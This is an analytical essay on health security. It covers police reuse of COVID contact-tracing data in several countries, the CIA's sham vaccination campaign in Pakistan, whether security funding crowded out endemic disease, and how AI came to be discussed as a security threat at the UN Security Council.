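Singapore released TraceTogether, one of the first contact-tracing apps, in March 2020. Phones running the app, or small tokens carried instead, exchanged Bluetooth signals with others nearby and kept an encrypted record of close contacts for 25 days. They did not record location. From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave blanket assurances that officials would use the data only to trace COVID-19 contacts, as an opposition member recalled in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021).

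Joining was not entirely voluntary. The government had tied the next stage of reopening to a sign-up rate of at least 70 per cent, according to the opposition leader, Singh (2021). The rate was around 50 per cent in early December 2020 and reportedly reached 70 per cent on 21 December.

Two weeks later a junior minister told parliament that the police could already obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, explained that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let the police order anyone to hand over a phone or token. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). The police had used the data once, in a murder investigation, according to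 Malay Mail (2021). The same power covered the national check-in system and BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

No official had set out to widen the programme. The general police power had existed from the start, so the ministers' promise was already false when they made it.

Within a month, the government introduced an urgent bill that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), explains the bill. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. The law restricted police use of the data but also legalised it, after ministers had said it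 would not happen.

Singapore later shut down TraceTogether and SafeEntry. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), officials had deleted all personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except data from a May 2020 murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Chng (2024), in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, argued for an audit. Without one, outsiders must rely on the government's statement that it deleted the data.

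### Check-in lists in Germany and Australia

In 2020 German restaurants had to write down their guests' contact details, and that summer police in several states used the paper lists to look for witnesses and suspects. Parliament responded in November by restricting the lists to contact tracing. Luca, a private app that most German states licensed in 2021, replaced the paper with a QR code. It encrypted the record of each visit so that nobody could read it unless the venue and the local health office both cooperated.

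In November 2021 a man had a fatal fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and police looked for guests who might have seen it. According to the company behind the contact-tracing app Luca, the health office simulated an infection in the system, and the restaurant then released its data. Police contacted 21 people. When journalists reported this in January 2022, the Mainz prosecutors admitted that there had been no legal basis and apologised, and the state's data protection commissioner began an inquiry. The broadcaster ZDF then counted more than 100 German investigations in which police or prosecutors had sought guests' details from paper lists or apps. Most states dropped Luca within months, partly because of the scandal and partly because overstretched health offices hardly used it.

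Germany had a clear law and sound encryption, but these failed to protect the data because the police could call the two offices whose staff could unlock it.

Australia's Parliament barred any use of the national app, COVIDSafe, beyond contact tracing (Fortune, 2021), but the states' own QR check-in systems had weaker rules at first. After a gunman killed the biker gang leader Nick Martin at a Perth speedway in December 2020, Western Australian police obtained the check-in records of 2,439 people who had been there, according to the Associated Press investigation *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022). The state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would see such data. Detectives solved the murder by other means, including footprints, phone tracking and a confession.

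Western Australia's parliament barred police from the check-in records in June 2021. Police in Queensland and Victoria had also sought check-in data, and lawmakers in both states tightened their rules too. Data from COVIDSafe, the federal contact-tracing app, was better protected. An official inspector found that intelligence agencies had incidentally collected some of it, but saw no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. This comparison slightly overstates how well the federal law worked, because the app held little data worth taking. The app found only two infections that tracers would otherwise have missed, and a new government scrapped it in August 2022.

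### Israel's security service

Israel assigned contact tracing to the Shin Bet, its domestic security agency. According to Brookings' *How Israel’s COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, the agency had for 18 years kept a secret database, known as "the Tool", with the location, call records and browsing history of every phone user in the country, though not the content of their messages. The health ministry sent the agency the names of people who tested positive. The Shin Bet returned a list of everyone who had been within two metres of them for at least 15 minutes in the previous two weeks, and the ministry ordered those people into quarantine.

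The agency did not want this work, and its head, Nadav Argaman, pleaded with the cabinet not to make it resume. This case fits poorly with the view that security services use epidemics to gain power, because the elected government pushed for the surveillance.

Cahane's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (2021) reports that Israel began the tracking around 8 March 2020 without any legal basis, as the state comptroller later found, and that emergency regulations authorising it followed a week later. On 26 April the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue without a law passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the judgment, translated into English in Versa's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), the court warned of a slippery slope towards using invasive methods without justification. The Knesset passed a temporary law in July.

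As a safeguard, the law let the government authorise the tracking for only 21 days at a time, but the government renewed the permission almost automatically, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). The law also required ministers to develop a civilian alternative, but they made little effort because they already had the Tool. About 40 per cent of the quarantine messages proved unjustified on examination, some because the system had mistaken people on different floors of a building for close contacts.

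The tracking's effectiveness is disputed. In the programme's first week, the health ministry credited it with finding about two-thirds of known sources of infection. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which challenged the programme in court, put the share at a fifth by that autumn and said the tracking had sent nearly 600,000 people into quarantine (ACRI (2021)). Both organisations were parties to the dispute, and neither figure shows what a good voluntary app would have found.

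On 1 March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court ordered an end to general tracking and limited the practice mainly to patients who would not cooperate with investigators. Justice Isaac Amit called Israel "the only Western democracy that enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the virus, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Later that month a Knesset committee stopped the tracking altogether, according to Mondaq, and the law expired in July.

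During clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem in May 2021, the Shin Bet texted hundreds of Palestinians to say that it had identified them as taking part in violence and would hold them accountable. Some only lived or worked nearby. Burke and colleagues present this as contact-tracing technology used against citizens, but the Shin Bet had the database and its counter-terrorism powers before the pandemic, and nothing suggests that it used the health ministry's data for the messages. It could probably have sent them if COVID-19 had never happened.

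The Shin Bet conceded errors in the wording and scope of the messages but defended the practice. In April 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition against the practice after the state assured it that lessons had been learned, according to ACRI's *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024). The court therefore set no limit on future messages, although it had limited the agency's contact tracing three years earlier.

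### Red codes in Henan

Chinese cities required residents to show a health code on their phones to board trains or enter many buildings. A green code let a person through. Infected people and their close contacts got a red code and had to quarantine.

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. By June many depositors were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, and found that their health codes had turned red. Xu Zhihao, who had tested negative in Tianjin, told Burke and colleagues that his code changed when he scanned it at Zhengzhou station, and that police took him to a basement where he met three other depositors. The city's inquiry found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, so the officials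 were also stopping people who had not yet set out.

The city punished five officials, one of whom ran a department for "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for preventing unrest. The inquiry did not explain how they had obtained the banks' customer lists. Three weeks after the punishments, nine depositors said their codes had turned red again, and the city blamed a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Some of the codes turned green within minutes of a call to the city hotline.

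*Regulating China’s health code system to prepare for future pandemics* attributes such misuse to a lack of systematic design and basic supervision. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The scandal became public mainly because the depositors were numerous and had a grievance that Chinese media could report. A single dissident had less protection. Yang Jiahao, who planned to take complaints to Beijing, said that his code turned red the day after he had dinner with a woman he believed was a state security handler. Guangzhou had reported a case nearby, but under the city's own rules that should have turned his code yellow, not red.

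### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

Police and security agencies in these countries took over data or systems that served a real health purpose, but in Pakistan the CIA set up the health programme itself. In early 2011 it suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad. It recruited Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani government doctor, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town, hoping that his nurses could collect DNA from children in the compound to compare with that of bin Laden's relatives.

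The vaccine was real, but Afridi moved his team from a poor district to the suburb around the compound before the first children had received all their doses. The CIA does not seem to have obtained the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the campaign in July.

Opponents of vaccination in north-western Pakistan had claimed for years that vaccinators were Western agents, and now one of them had been. In June 2012 Taliban commanders in Waziristan, on the Afghan border, banned polio vaccination, and that December gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days. Attacks on vaccinators have continued.

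The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann published the most careful estimate of the damage in 2022. They compared children born before and after the exposure in districts with high and low electoral support for Islamist parties, because Taliban propaganda about the campaign was likely to persuade more parents where support was high. Vaccination rates in the high-support districts fell by 23 to 39 per cent relative to the low-support districts. This is good evidence of harm, but it does not measure the national decline in vaccination and cannot separate the effect of the CIA's actions from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda.

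Polio case counts are a poor measure of the effect of Afridi's sham vaccination campaign. Pakistan recorded 198 cases in 2011, 58 in 2012 and 306 in 2014, mostly in areas where militants kept vaccinators out. The commanders in Waziristan had demanded an end to American drone strikes as a condition for lifting their ban on vaccination, so they might have imposed it even without the sham campaign. The campaign plausibly made parents refuse vaccines, while the ban and the killings of vaccinators stopped vaccination teams from reaching children.

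After the deans of 12 American schools of public health protested, the White House disclosed in 2014 that the CIA's director had forbidden the agency to use vaccination programmes or their workers as cover. No statute backs this promise. A later director could withdraw it in secret, and people in Abbottabad cannot check whether it is being kept. Distrust of health workers can also weaken outbreak detection, since the WHO's unofficial reports start with people willing to talk to them.

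### What kept data from reaching other users

In the spring of 2020, engineers and governments argued over where to store contact-tracing records. In a centralised system, a patient's list of contacts goes to a server that officials can read. In a decentralised one, each phone broadcasts random codes that change about every 15 minutes and stores the codes it receives from other phones. A person who tests positive uploads only the codes their own phone sent. Other phones download these and check them against the codes they have stored, so the server never holds a record of who met whom. Apple and Google built this method into their phones in May 2020. Germany used it in its official Corona-Warn-App, and Britain adopted it after abandoning a trial of a centralised design.

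| System | Who could identify people from the data | Rule on other uses at the start | Known use outside health |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | The government, with a user's phone or token | Ministers' assurances only | One murder investigation |
| Luca, Germany | A health office and a venue together | Federal law barred them | Search for witnesses in Mainz |
| Check-in records, Western Australia | The state | The premier's promise | One murder investigation |
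| COVIDSafe, Australia | Health officials, after a user uploaded data | Federal law barred them | None |
| Health codes, Henan | Local officials | Codes were for epidemic control | Blocking bank protesters |
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Nobody | Data protection law | None |

Germany offers the best comparison. The same police forces obtained data from paper lists and from Luca, but are not known to have obtained any from the Corona-Warn-App, which tens of millions of people had downloaded. An officer who asked for its records would have received random codes. Keeping data on the phone was not enough by itself to protect it in Singapore, where the government could decrypt TraceTogether data.

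Under the decentralised design, health officials cannot see the contacts either, so they must rely on people to act on a warning. Still, by one estimate the British app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

Legal limits had the most effect where an independent body could enforce them. Israel's court and parliament stopped a programme that the government wanted to keep, and Australian legislatures closed the legal gaps that their police had used. In Henan, by contrast, the city authorities investigated themselves. Officials in Mainz ignored a prohibition, but because it existed they had to apologise and the practice became a scandal.

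### Whether the powers lasted

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Burke and colleagues that any intervention that increases the state's power to monitor people is "a ratcheting system", and that such power is very unlikely to go away. The later record of contact-tracing systems mostly contradicts him. TraceTogether, COVIDSafe, the Corona-Warn-App and the British app have all closed, Luca no longer traces contacts, and India switched off the tracing function of its national app and deleted the data. Israel also gave police the power to check the phone locations of people in isolation, then let it lapse within weeks, in April 2020.

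The claim is better supported for surveillance that already existed or had other uses from the start. The Shin Bet still has its database. Police in Hyderabad, India, used facial recognition software to find people without masks, but they had been building up such tools before the pandemic and defend them as a way to fight crime. In China, Guangdong province said in early 2023 that it had deleted its health code data, but some other regions planned to keep theirs for digital government, according to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete news report probing return of COVID tracking* (2023) reported that in December censors removed an article investigating claims that Guangdong and Sichuan had brought the code back. It is therefore hard to know whether they had.

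These cases are not a fair sample of the many countries that ran tracing systems. Journalists looked for abuses, which makes reuse of the data seem more common than it was. But secret reuse leaves no record for journalists to find. Singapore's became public only because a member of parliament asked about it.

A government can also return to a surveillance power after losing it. In November 2021 Israeli officials used the Shin Bet's Tool in an exercise that simulated a new variant. When Omicron appeared weeks later, the government authorised actual use of the Tool within days, and the Supreme Court allowed it for a short period. That use ended after five days because too few Knesset members would vote for a new law.

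## What happened to endemic disease

Critics of health security expected it to "crowd out" endemic diseases, meaning that it would draw money, staff and political attention away from them. These diseases kill steadily but rarely threaten rich countries. The usual examples are malaria, tuberculosis (TB) and the neglected tropical diseases, a group of some 20 conditions, such as river blindness and sleeping sickness, that mostly affect poor people in hot countries.

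People often use that term for different losses. Suppose a country receives $10 million a year for malaria when donors begin to spend heavily on AIDS there. If malaria aid then falls to $8 million, malaria patients have lost funding they used to have. If it rises to $12 million while AIDS aid rises tenfold, malaria's share of the total falls, but its patients are better off than before. They may still have lost something, because malaria aid might have reached $15 million without the spending on AIDS. That loss does not appear in any budget, so researchers have to estimate it.

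AIDS is an imperfect test of the charge that security language diverts aid from endemic disease. HIV is itself endemic in much of Africa, and the security argument was only one of several reasons donors paid for treatment. If AIDS money did crowd out other aid, security language is only partly to blame.

### AIDS money and other health aid

Jeremy Shiffman's *Donor funding priorities for communicable disease control in the developing world* (2006) was one of the first counts of health aid by disease. It covered the grants that 42 major donors made for 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003. Acute respiratory infections, mainly pneumonia, caused more than a quarter of the illness and death from these diseases but received less than 3 per cent of the money. Most of those years came before the boom in AIDS funding, so donors were already neglecting pneumonia when it began.

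In an editorial that December, *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda*, he called the new priority given to AIDS a reason for celebration and thought it might have strengthened commitment to other health problems. But he warned that it was diverting attention and resources. One of his examples, according to the Center for Global Development's *HIV/AIDS Response Crowding Out Other Health Initiatives?* (2006), was American funding for health systems, which fell sharply between 1998 and 2003 while American aid for AIDS surged.

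His figures for donors as a whole were less alarming. According to a later commentary from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, AIDS's share of donors' health commitments rose from about 5 per cent in 1992–93 to about 30 per cent in 2003–05. Total commitments quadrupled over the same period, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion in constant dollars, so the money left for everything else roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, but much more slowly than aid for AIDS.

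Family planning was the exception. Shiffman found that its funding shrank in real terms, while *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs* puts funding for reproductive health at $890 million in 1992 and $887 million in 2005. Even a flat budget bought less per woman, because the number of women of childbearing age was growing. Besides AIDS, another possible cause is that the Bush administration withheld money from the UN Population Fund from 2002 in a dispute over abortion in China.

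In 2009 Shiffman and two colleagues extended the count to 2007 and found that the AIDS share of health aid had grown from 5.5 per cent in 1998 to almost half. The 2007 figure became famous, but it depends on what one counts as health aid. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* gives the 2007 share as either 23 or 47 per cent, depending on the data source. The lower figure comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which also counts money from charities and foundations. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) presents newer IHME data, in which AIDS received 24 per cent of health aid over the whole of the 2000s and health systems received 18 per cent.

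Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, compared aid to the same countries over time to test whether those that received more for AIDS then received less for other purposes than would otherwise be expected. They found that AIDS money displaced aid for malaria and for the health sector generally, but not aid for TB. Because malaria aid was growing fast worldwide in these years, this suggests that malaria patients gained, but less than they would have without the AIDS boom. A regression of this kind cannot fully separate displacement from a donor's decision to send AIDS money to one country and malaria money to another.

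American health aid looks similar over a longer period. *'Show me the money'*, which covers 1995 to 2019, concludes that the AIDS money seems to have been additional, since total aid rose along with it, while the shares going to health systems and reproductive health fell.

The sums could still be far out of line with a country's needs. According to the same study, Rwanda received $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria when 3 per cent of its people had HIV and malaria was the leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources" and blamed the donors. In Uganda and Ethiopia, AIDS money in 2003 and 2004 exceeded the government's entire yearly health budget. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* summarises articles by Roger England, who argued from such figures that AIDS received far more money than its share of the global disease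 burden justified. The comparison is a little unfair, because a course of malaria pills costs very little and HIV treatment lasts for life, so spending per patient would differ even if donors cared equally about both diseases.

Health aid can also displace governments' own health spending. Apeagyei and colleagues cite research finding that each extra dollar of health aid given through a government led it to spend 62 cents less of its own revenue on health. When aid fell, governments did not significantly raise their spending to make up for it. But *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* mentions a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments spent more on HIV as donors did. Governments may also be responding differently to the recent cuts, since Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that 49 of 54 African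 countries have raised their health spending, though not by enough to replace the lost aid.

### Nurses and laboratories

Staff are harder to add than money. A country short of nurses cannot train more within a year or two, so an AIDS programme that pays better or offers travel allowances can take them from other work. According to *Exploring perceived effects from loss of PEPFAR support for outreach*, donors in sub-Saharan Africa mostly funded outreach through separate programmes, which drew health workers away from their regular duties. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* quotes a provincial official in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who complained that "HIV takes over other health priorities", and a donor's representative in Ghana who called the amount of AIDS money "disastrous". These are opinions, although the donor's representative had no obvious reason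 to exaggerate.

In a 2012 study of sub-Saharan Africa, the health economist Karen Grépin measured the effect on patients. Where donors gave more for HIV, pregnant women were more likely to have their blood tested, a service that HIV programmes need anyway, but children were less likely to receive some vaccines. The harm was greatest in countries with the fewest health workers, which is consistent with the programmes competing for staff.

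AIDS money did not cause all of the decline in ordinary care. Anne Case and Christina Paxson of Princeton University studied household surveys from 14 African countries and found that antenatal care and childhood vaccination worsened most in the regions with the most HIV. These regions began to fall behind in the mid-1990s, several years before the large sums arrived. The epidemic was filling hospital beds and killing nurses, and researchers whose data start in 2003 could easily attribute that damage to the aid programmes.

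Treatment reversed some of that damage. *The HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa* lists evidence that antiretroviral drugs kept health workers alive, reduced deaths in the whole population and lowered the incidence of TB, which kills many people with untreated HIV. Some AIDS money also benefited other patients, such as the estimated $640 million that PEPFAR spent in 2007 on strengthening health systems, including training staff. So where AIDS was common, the programmes probably helped general health care more than they hurt it. The case against them is stronger in countries like Ethiopia, where 1.4 per cent of people had HIV and other patients would have seen few of these benefits.

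### Preparedness money and deaths

Most security attention moved from AIDS to outbreaks, so preparedness is a more direct test of the charge. The next table uses 2019, the last year before COVID-19 changed budgets. The aid figures come from IHME, except the share for neglected tropical diseases, which comes from a study of 2003–07 by the health economists Bernhard Liese and Liane Schubert. The deaths are rounded UNAIDS and WHO estimates, and the last column divides aid by deaths.

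| Purpose | Health aid in 2019 | Share of health aid | Deaths a year | Aid per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | $9.5 billion | 23% | 0.7 million | $14,000 |
| Malaria | about $2.3 billion | 6% | 0.6 million | $4,000 |
| Tuberculosis | about $1.7 billion | 4% | 1.4 million | $1,200 |
| Neglected tropical diseases | – | 0.6% (2003–07) | 0.1 to 0.2 million | – |
| Pandemic preparedness | $374 million | under 1% | Very few in 2019 | – |

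The gap in aid between HIV and TB is striking, but aid is only part of what is spent on each disease. Figures in *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* imply that donors paid for about 37 per cent of HIV spending in low- and middle-income countries and 16 per cent of TB spending. Governments in countries such as China, India and South Africa pay for most of their own TB care. The neglected tropical diseases look less neglected if one counts the drugs that companies donate, but death counts understate the neglect because these diseases blind and disfigure far more people than they kill.

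Preparedness took little money from these diseases before 2020. If donors had moved all preparedness aid to malaria, malaria aid would have risen by about 16 per cent, which would have saved many lives but left the basic imbalance in place. The larger sums came after outbreaks had started, as with the American emergency money for Ebola and Zika, and Congress might never have approved that money for malaria.

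Deaths in a single year are also a poor measure of a rare, severe event, so it is better to average deaths over the time between disasters. The WHO estimated that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about four-fifths of them in middle-income countries. If a pandemic on that scale comes once a century, it kills about 150,000 people in an average year, and if it comes every 50 years, about 300,000. The 2019 preparedness budget then works out at between $1,200 and $2,500 per expected death, which is comparable with spending per TB death and far below spending per HIV death.

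This supports spending on preparedness in principle, but nobody knows how often pandemics come. Donors should also ask what an extra dollar achieves, as well as how many people a disease kills. Bed nets are proven to reduce child deaths, while the evidence that preparedness programmes reduce pandemic deaths is much weaker, as tests of the Global Health Security Index during COVID-19 showed. In *Global health security and universal health coverage*, Wenham, Katz and colleagues (2019) grant that the severity of outbreaks explains the considerable investment in preparing for them. They add that fear also leads to spending on measures with little effect, such as airport screening for Ebola in rich countries, which they call a political placebo.

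Outbreaks can also increase deaths from other diseases. During the West African Ebola epidemic, patients avoided clinics and many clinics closed. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that halving access to care would have caused about 10,600 extra deaths from malaria, HIV and TB in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, nearly as many as Ebola caused. The 50% drop in access was an assumption, so the total is uncertain, but ending the epidemic earlier would clearly have helped malaria patients too.

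In 2026, donors found new money for Ebola, a frightening disease, while cutting aid for more familiar ones. According to Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation*, the United States committed $500 million to the Ebola response and the European Union pledged €493 million in emergency assistance for the region, while Congo and Uganda were losing almost half of their health aid. The OECD projects that aid will fall by 60 per cent for malaria control and 57 per cent for TB, the largest percentage falls it reports for any part of health aid. The Ebola money did not cause these cuts, most of which governments had decided before the outbreak.

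Preparedness in poor countries is also poorly funded. By the OECD's figures, spending on it per person in low-income countries is less than one-thirtieth of that in advanced economies. If donors had diverted aid from endemic disease to protect rich countries from outbreaks elsewhere, they would presumably have paid for more laboratories in the places where outbreaks begin.

### What COVID-19 did to other care

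COVID-19 caused the clearest absolute losses. The WHO found that health workers diagnosed 5.8 million people with TB in 2020, down from 7.1 million in 2019, although the number falling ill had hardly changed. Untreated patients died or infected others, and TB deaths rose for the first time in more than a decade. Spending on TB services in low- and middle-income countries also fell, from $6.0 billion in 2019 to $5.4 billion in 2021. The WHO later estimated that the disruption had caused almost half a million extra TB deaths between 2020 and 2022.

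The Global Fund's results for 2020 show how unevenly the disruption fell in the countries it supports:

- HIV tests fell by 22 per cent, and the number of people reached by HIV prevention programmes by 11 per cent.
- The number of people treated for TB fell by about a million, or 18 per cent, and for drug-resistant TB by 19 per cent.
- Tests for malaria fell by 4 per cent.
- The number of people taking antiretroviral drugs rose by 9 per cent.

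Clinics could give HIV patients several months of pills at once, but they could not find new TB cases among people who stayed at home. Lockdowns and fear of infection explain much of the drop in TB diagnoses. Governments also moved TB nurses and chest doctors to COVID-19 wards and used TB testing machines for COVID-19 tests. This was crowding out in the strict sense, though often a reasonable choice in the first weeks.

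Malaria services held up better than the WHO had feared. In April 2020 it published a worst case in which malaria deaths in sub-Saharan Africa would double to 769,000 if countries suspended bed net campaigns and most patients could not get medicine. Most countries went ahead with the campaigns, often delivering nets door to door. The WHO first estimated that malaria killed 627,000 people worldwide in 2020, 69,000 more than in 2019, and attributed about two-thirds of the increase to disrupted services.

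Emergency money helped with the recovery. The Global Fund set up a COVID-19 programme that grew to more than $4 billion, most of it from the United States, and countries used part of it to keep their HIV, TB and malaria programmes running. TB diagnoses recovered to 7.5 million in 2022, above the 2019 level, and reached 8.3 million in 2024, when TB deaths had fallen to about 1.2 million. By contrast, the WHO estimated 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, still more than before the pandemic. Population growth, drug resistance, insecticide resistance and war probably now contribute more to this than COVID-19 does.

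Total health aid rose and fell much faster than any of these programmes. Apeagyei and colleagues put it at $80.3 billion in 2021 and $49.6 billion in 2024, a pattern they describe as panic and neglect. *Global Health's Evolution and Search for Identity* puts the 2021 total at almost $46 billion without COVID-19 money, so most of the pandemic money came on top of other health aid. Apeagyei and colleagues expected a further fall of 22 per cent in 2025. IHME's newer estimates, published by Think Global Health in October 2026, are a fall of 12 per cent in 2025 and another 5 per cent in 2026.

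The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) covers the first year of the cuts. Treatment largely held up. According to TimesLIVE's *Aid cuts threaten disease prevention progress, warns Global Fund chief* (2026), the number of people on HIV treatment in the fund's countries rose by 1.3 million to 26.9 million, and 7.4 million people received TB treatment, about the same as the year before. Countries handed out 196 million bed nets, up from 162 million, but they usually distribute nets in campaigns every three years, so yearly totals vary for reasons unrelated to aid. TB programmes had trouble finding and diagnosing patients, and some malaria programmes ran short of medicine. Peter Sands, the fund's head, said it was too early to know the effect on infections and deaths, and that he did not want anyone to conclude that "we could survive with less money".

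### Joining health security to ordinary care

Many health experts conclude that countries should stop running outbreak control and ordinary health care separately. *Fragmented health systems in COVID-19* (Lal, Erondu et al., 2020) makes the best-known case for joining health security to universal health coverage, the goal of good care for everyone without financial hardship. The argument is that people who can afford a clinic go there early, so staff notice an unusual illness sooner, and people who trust the clinic are more likely to cooperate in an emergency. In Ituri in early 2026, for example, clinics with enough malaria tests and a working laboratory might have noticed earlier that some of the fevers were not malaria.

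The manuscript version, *Fragmented health system resiliency to COVID-19*, compares places by what they had invested in. The United States had excellent laboratories, but many people lacked adequate insurance. Lombardy in northern Italy had universal care but neglected testing and community health work and left its health workers unprotected. Neighbouring Veneto combined universal care with widespread testing and home visits, and did much better. The manuscript also lists Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam and the Indian state of Kerala among the places that had both. In April 2020, Nigeria followed up more than 98 per cent of the contacts of known patients with the help of 50,000 local informants whom the polio programme had recruited.

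Lal and colleagues, writing in the first year of the pandemic, warned that the picture could change. They counted Hong Kong among the successes, but in early 2022 it had one of the highest death rates in the world because many of its old people were unvaccinated. The places on their list also differ in other ways, such as experience with SARS. *Global health security and universal health coverage* (Assefa, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.66 between countries' scores for health security and for universal coverage. Rich countries tend to score well on both, so the correlation does not show that either improves the other.

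They propose that countries build outbreak capacities into universal health systems, merge the separate funding streams, measure how well a system keeps ordinary services going in a crisis, and put the poorest and most marginalised people first. They also want donors to let poor countries fold single-disease programmes into the general system, and those countries to raise their own health funding to at least 5 per cent of national income. Governments in low-income countries typically spend little more than 1 per cent, and at the time only four African countries were keeping a promise made in Abuja to devote 15 per cent of their budgets to health.

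The main objection to a joint agenda is that it hides real choices. Wenham and colleagues point out that the two goals protect different people from different risks. Universal coverage protects families from illness and the cost of treating it, which almost every family will face, while health security protects a population, and often other countries' trade, from an outbreak that may never come. A poor government that can fund only a surveillance laboratory or an insurance scheme must still choose, and its leaders may favour insurance before an election and surveillance when they are looking for donors. If officials can describe either choice as serving both goals, it becomes harder to see which goal was neglected. Wenham later raised a related worry, that wider use of the security label could weaken its power to signal an emergency.

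For *Towards a coherent global health architecture*, Lal (2025) interviewed 31 senior officials and campaigners about the idea in 2024. Most saw the two goals as dependent on each other, but several explained why joining them is difficult. Donors want results they can count, and progress is harder to show when budgets are merged. Staff have careers in the separate programmes. One campaigner feared that talk of both goals at once would let governments overlook who actually receives care. A former official from a rich country said that universal coverage had been "forgotten [and] deprioritized" during the pandemic, so political time seems to have been scarce, though interviews cannot show how much progress was lost as a result.

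Merging the agendas matters most for staff and laboratories, which serve both purposes. Keeping separate targets and published budgets for each agenda would answer much of the objection. Wenham and colleagues similarly recommend strengthening health systems as the common means to two distinct goals. Think Global Health reports that regional development banks increased their health funding by an estimated 32 per cent in 2026, apparently for health systems. But these banks mostly lend, and many countries that need the money are already heavily in debt.

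## How AI came to be treated as a security threat, and who compares it with pandemics

The UN Security Council first discussed artificial intelligence in July 2023, 23 years after it first discussed AIDS. In both cases, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency wanted a meeting. Seven weeks before the AI meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Meta's leaders had not signed.

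The press release mainly compares AI with nuclear weapons and says little about pandemics. Dan Hendrycks, the group's director, mentioned disease once, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. That may be true of the public, but by the end of 2019 governments had binding rules on reporting outbreaks and a published ranking of their preparedness. COVID-19 is a better example of governments failing to use their institutions than of governments having none.

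The signatories did not say who should act or how. Ranking AI with pandemics also did not imply much funding, since pandemic preparedness received less than 1 per cent of health aid in 2019.

### What the Security Council was asked to do

The Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, was one of the main events of Britain's presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology's speed and reach "utterly unprecedented". He asked members to "exercise leadership on AI" and to work towards common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight, which a regulator might ask for in any industry, according to the United Nations' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*. China said AI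 should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The Council met on AI again in December 2024, chaired by the United States, and in September 2025, chaired by South Korea.

The speakers were more alarmed on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed a meeting chaired by France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Bengio told members that the danger "does not respect the borders we defend", as health officials have long said of viruses.

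Amodei made the most specific requests. He wanted agreements banning countries from using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms and stronger regulation. The American delegate opposed any global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

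None of the Council's earlier meetings on AI led to a resolution, and news reports of the 2026 meeting mention none. The Council adopted a resolution on AIDS six months after first discussing it, and one on Ebola on the day of its emergency meeting in 2014. The United States led the campaign in both cases, but on AI it is the most powerful member of the audience and has refused to support the effort.

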